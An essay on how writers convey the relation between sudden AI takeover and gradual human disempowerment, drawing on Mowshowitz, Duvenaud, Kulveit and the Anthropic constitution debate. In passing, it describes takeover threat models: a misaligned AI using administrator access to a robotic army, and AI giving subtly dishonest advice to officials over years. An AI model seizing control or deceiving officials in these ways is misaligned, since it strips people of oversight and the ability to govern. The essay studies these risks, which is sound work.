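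The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sorts existential risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and overwhelming, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and weakened institutions build up and make one another worse, until society collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

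Kasirzadeh's categories describe how a catastrophe unfolds, which is separate from whether AI obeys, and they don't suggest that anyone has solved alignment. An AI that gave slightly dishonest advice to thousands of officials for ten years would be misaligned, and the damage would be accumulative. A general could also use an obedient robot army to carry out a decisive coup. Someone who assumed that alignment research deals only with decisive risks would therefore underestimate how much it could do about accumulative ones. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit the accumulative category perfectly, since it could end in a rich and orderly society that people no longer run, without a collapse.

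### Which danger comes first

Mowshowitz does more than any of the other writers to stop readers from overlooking alignment. He opens *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* with the condition that nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and puts "solve alignment" in quotation marks in the same sentence. In the next paragraph, he warns that other disasters could happen "earlier, faster and more dramatically", especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails.

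Mowshowitz divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, where they must keep control of a world full of AI systems more capable than they are. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that methods of aligning individual systems are "not sufficient". Mowshowitz calls the technical plans "necessary but not sufficient", which rules out the idea that alignment is unimportant.

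Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have a 60% chance of failing in Phase 1 and, if they get through it, a 90% chance of failing in Phase 2. The overall chance of gradual disempowerment is then 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. A reader who forgets the proviso will remember the 90% and think gradual disempowerment is the greater danger, even though failure in Phase 1 is more likely, at 60% compared with 36%.

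Now suppose alignment research halves the chance of failing in Phase 1, to 30%. The chance of gradual disempowerment rises to 63% (0.7 × 0.9), even though the total risk falls from 96% to 93%. So if a writer becomes more worried about gradual disempowerment, readers can't tell whether it's because alignment is going well or because Phase 2 looks harder than before, unless the writer says so.

Kulveit called the risk from sudden jumps in AI capabilities "real and unacceptably high", even while complaining that people kept changing the subject to other risks. He also thinks that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control doesn't come first.

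Putting alignment first may lead people to put off everything else. Mowshowitz partly accepts this delay because an aligned AI could reasonably help with Phase 2, whereas asking an AI to solve alignment is dangerous when nobody knows yet whether it is aligned. But Mowshowitz doesn't want this to be the main plan, because by then people may already have done things they can't undo, such as making extremely capable AI available to everyone.

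Duvenaud expects the dangers in a different order from Mowshowitz, who treats alignment as a problem that people have to solve before they face the next one. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely future is one in which people get some way into gradual disempowerment and "then we screw up alignment", or lose control in some other, much faster way. His version gives readers less reason to think of alignment as something that people will finish, because each new system has to be aligned too, and people will have less power to deal with a failure.

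Mowshowitz also warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested five to ten years, and Mowshowitz thought people could pass the point of no return sooner. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes Dalrymple, who in early 2025 was far more worried than he is now. He expected that people might lose control irrecoverably within one to five years, but that extinction would take ten to twenty. Giving both estimates helps, because a reader who hears only the later one may think there is plenty of time to work on alignment.

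### How one danger leads to the other

Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours an example of how gradual disempowerment could make a coup easier. If someone goes on the radio today and claims to be the new president, people can call soldiers they know to ask what is going on, and the soldiers may refuse to go along with it. Once robots have replaced most of the army, there is no one to call, and whoever has administrator access to the robots can take over without persuading anybody.

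The person with access in this example is human, but a misaligned AI with access would have the same advantage. This is one way gradual disempowerment could raise the risk of takeover, as one of the paper's authors expects it to. Readers who understand this link are less likely to think they must choose which danger to believe in.

Explaining the connection between the two risks could still draw people away from alignment work. If keeping people in the army makes an AI takeover harder, someone whose only goal is to prevent takeover might leave technical research to campaign for human soldiers. That person would have understood the argument correctly, and might even be making a good decision.

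Aligned AI could also help people resist gradual disempowerment. In the interview, Duvenaud called this "the biggest reason for hope". He doubted that it would be enough, but thought that if things go well, aligned AI will probably be the reason. Listeners who accept this view have a reason to think alignment matters.

Separating the two risks too sharply would hide cases in which a remedy for one makes the other worse. For example, some researchers have proposed paying AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned. One of the paper's authors thought this made sense "locally", but wondered what would happen if people did it a lot. The payments would give AI systems wealth, and AI systems owning a growing share of the world's wealth is part of what the paper warns about. A specialist who thought only about alignment might not notice this problem.

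### Anthropic and the question of handing over decisions

On 22 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The company explained in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude should generally put safety ahead of its other aims, even ethics, when they conflict. Anthropic defines safety as not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because today's models may have bad values or make mistakes.

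In giving that reason, the company plainly admits that alignment isn't solved, though it might be expected to sound confident about its product. A customer who read it would have no good reason to think otherwise. But the rule applies to Claude's actions, and gradual disempowerment depends mostly on what people do. If a firm dismisses the last manager who checked Claude's work, the firm has given up its oversight without Claude undermining it.

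The words "present phase" also leave open what comes afterwards, which became the subject of a public argument in November. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and often should. It also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

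Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which addresses the worry about takeover. According to Axios, however, the employees were talking about people giving up power voluntarily, which can happen no matter how well Claude respects oversight. Readers who didn't know the difference could easily have thought Anthropic had answered the employees' concern.

Amodei's own reply addressed the issue more directly, though Axios stood by its story. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that carries out a task such as driving a car.

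The distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear at the extremes, but gradual disempowerment happens in between. Duvenaud expects politicians to use AI advisers because the advisers make them better at their jobs, and to end up as "passthroughs" for what the AI recommends. A minister could delegate the tasks of drafting a bill, estimating its cost and answering letters about it without ever deciding to let AI govern.

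Some people who worry about gradual disempowerment still accept handing over decisions to AI. Duvenaud thinks a good future probably involves leaving most decisions to AI, provided that people would approve of the results if the AI asked them. Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that it could be "a grave mistake" to refuse to hand over control to aligned AI, but only once there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. A short news report is likely to leave out that condition, which makes "we should hand over decisions" sound as if somebody already has such an AI.

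### What the caveats cost

Caveats make a text longer, and people who summarise it may leave them out. Duvenaud's interview with 80,000 Hours opens with an invitation to imagine big breakthroughs in alignment, "maybe around 2028". About 15 minutes in, Wiblin reminds listeners that this is for the sake of argument. At around 19 minutes, Duvenaud says he expects a faster loss of control to follow the gradual one, but his remark about underinvestment in alignment comes after an hour and 56 minutes, when many listeners will have stopped.

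A forum post credited to the episode's host introduces the interview to people who may never listen to it. The introduction warns that humans will lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told", but leaves out the remark that alignment research needs more money. That remark appears in the interview extracts, near the bottom of a long page.

The post also reports Duvenaud's estimate of a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the loss of nearly everything he values. Wiblin had asked for separate figures for sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave a single overall figure, which presumably includes the failures of alignment that he considers part of the most likely future. The post places this figure right after the claim that people could lose control even if they solve alignment, so it looks like the probability of gradual disempowerment with alignment solved.

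Duvenaud was more careful to prevent another possible misunderstanding. He had argued that people who live on government payments might have to compete for a fixed sum, which would weaken the case for letting everyone pursue their own goals. He then said that it would be "a huge tragedy" if the podcast made people think they were already in such a contest, and that people should protect liberalism until circumstances change a lot. He named the wrong conclusion in the same part of the conversation as the argument that might suggest it. An equally direct warning about alignment would have fitted well in the opening minutes.

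Mowshowitz ends *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* by telling readers not to treat the scenario as "a reason to assume we solve our other problems". Mowshowitz expects this to be difficult, because people tend to demand a single argument or a single way things could go wrong. If that is right, some readers will not take in both dangers, however carefully a writer connects them.

Even expert readers can confuse the two risks after a paper has repeatedly distinguished them. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Kulveit and colleagues had given no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans. They hadn't tried to give one because their scenario doesn't need collusion, and one of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that the word never appears in the paper. Cowen seems to have read a scenario about gradual change as one about takeover, though that mistake wouldn't lead anyone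 to neglect alignment.

Warning readers about several dangers at once can also lead them to despair. A young reader of Mowshowitz's post found the argument convincing and asked how an ordinary person was supposed to live with such a bleak future. Someone who thinks people will probably fail in Phase 1, and will almost certainly fail in Phase 2 if they get past Phase 1, may see no point in working on either. Despair could reduce effort on alignment as much as believing that alignment was solved, though this reader hadn't concluded that it was.

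### One sentence, three ways

The forum introduction to Duvenaud's interview is a good test because many people will read nothing else. In short, it warns that humans will lose control even if every AI does exactly what it's told.

- **Version 1:** "Nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what it's told, and humans could lose control even if somebody worked it out."
- **Version 2:** "To stay in control, humans need AI that does what it's told, but they also need institutions that still serve them."
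- **Version 3:** "Humans could lose control suddenly to AI that disobeys or slowly to AI that obeys, and research on both dangers needs more money."

The table shows which conclusions a reader who believed each sentence could still draw.

| Sentence | Alignment is solved | Alignment is unimportant | Money should leave alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Version 1 | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
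| Version 2 | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Version 3 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Harder to justify |

Version 1 corrects the factual mistake, but a reader might think there is no point in solving a problem if people will lose control anyway. Version 2 prevents that by making obedient AI a requirement. But it leaves open whether anyone can build such AI, and someone with a helpful chatbot might assume the requirement has already been met.

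Version 3 does the most to keep the two risks apart, but it makes a claim about funding that not every writer believes. A writer who thinks the next grant should go to gradual disempowerment can't honestly use it, and should explain why they think so instead. Version 3 also doesn't mention that handing over work to AI slowly could make a sudden takeover easier.

All three versions are 21 to 23 words long, compared with 13 for the original, so an editor in a hurry might well shorten them. Version 1 is probably best for a newspaper, because few of its readers have grants to give and the first half would still be true and useful if the second half were cut. Version 3 would be better for a funder.
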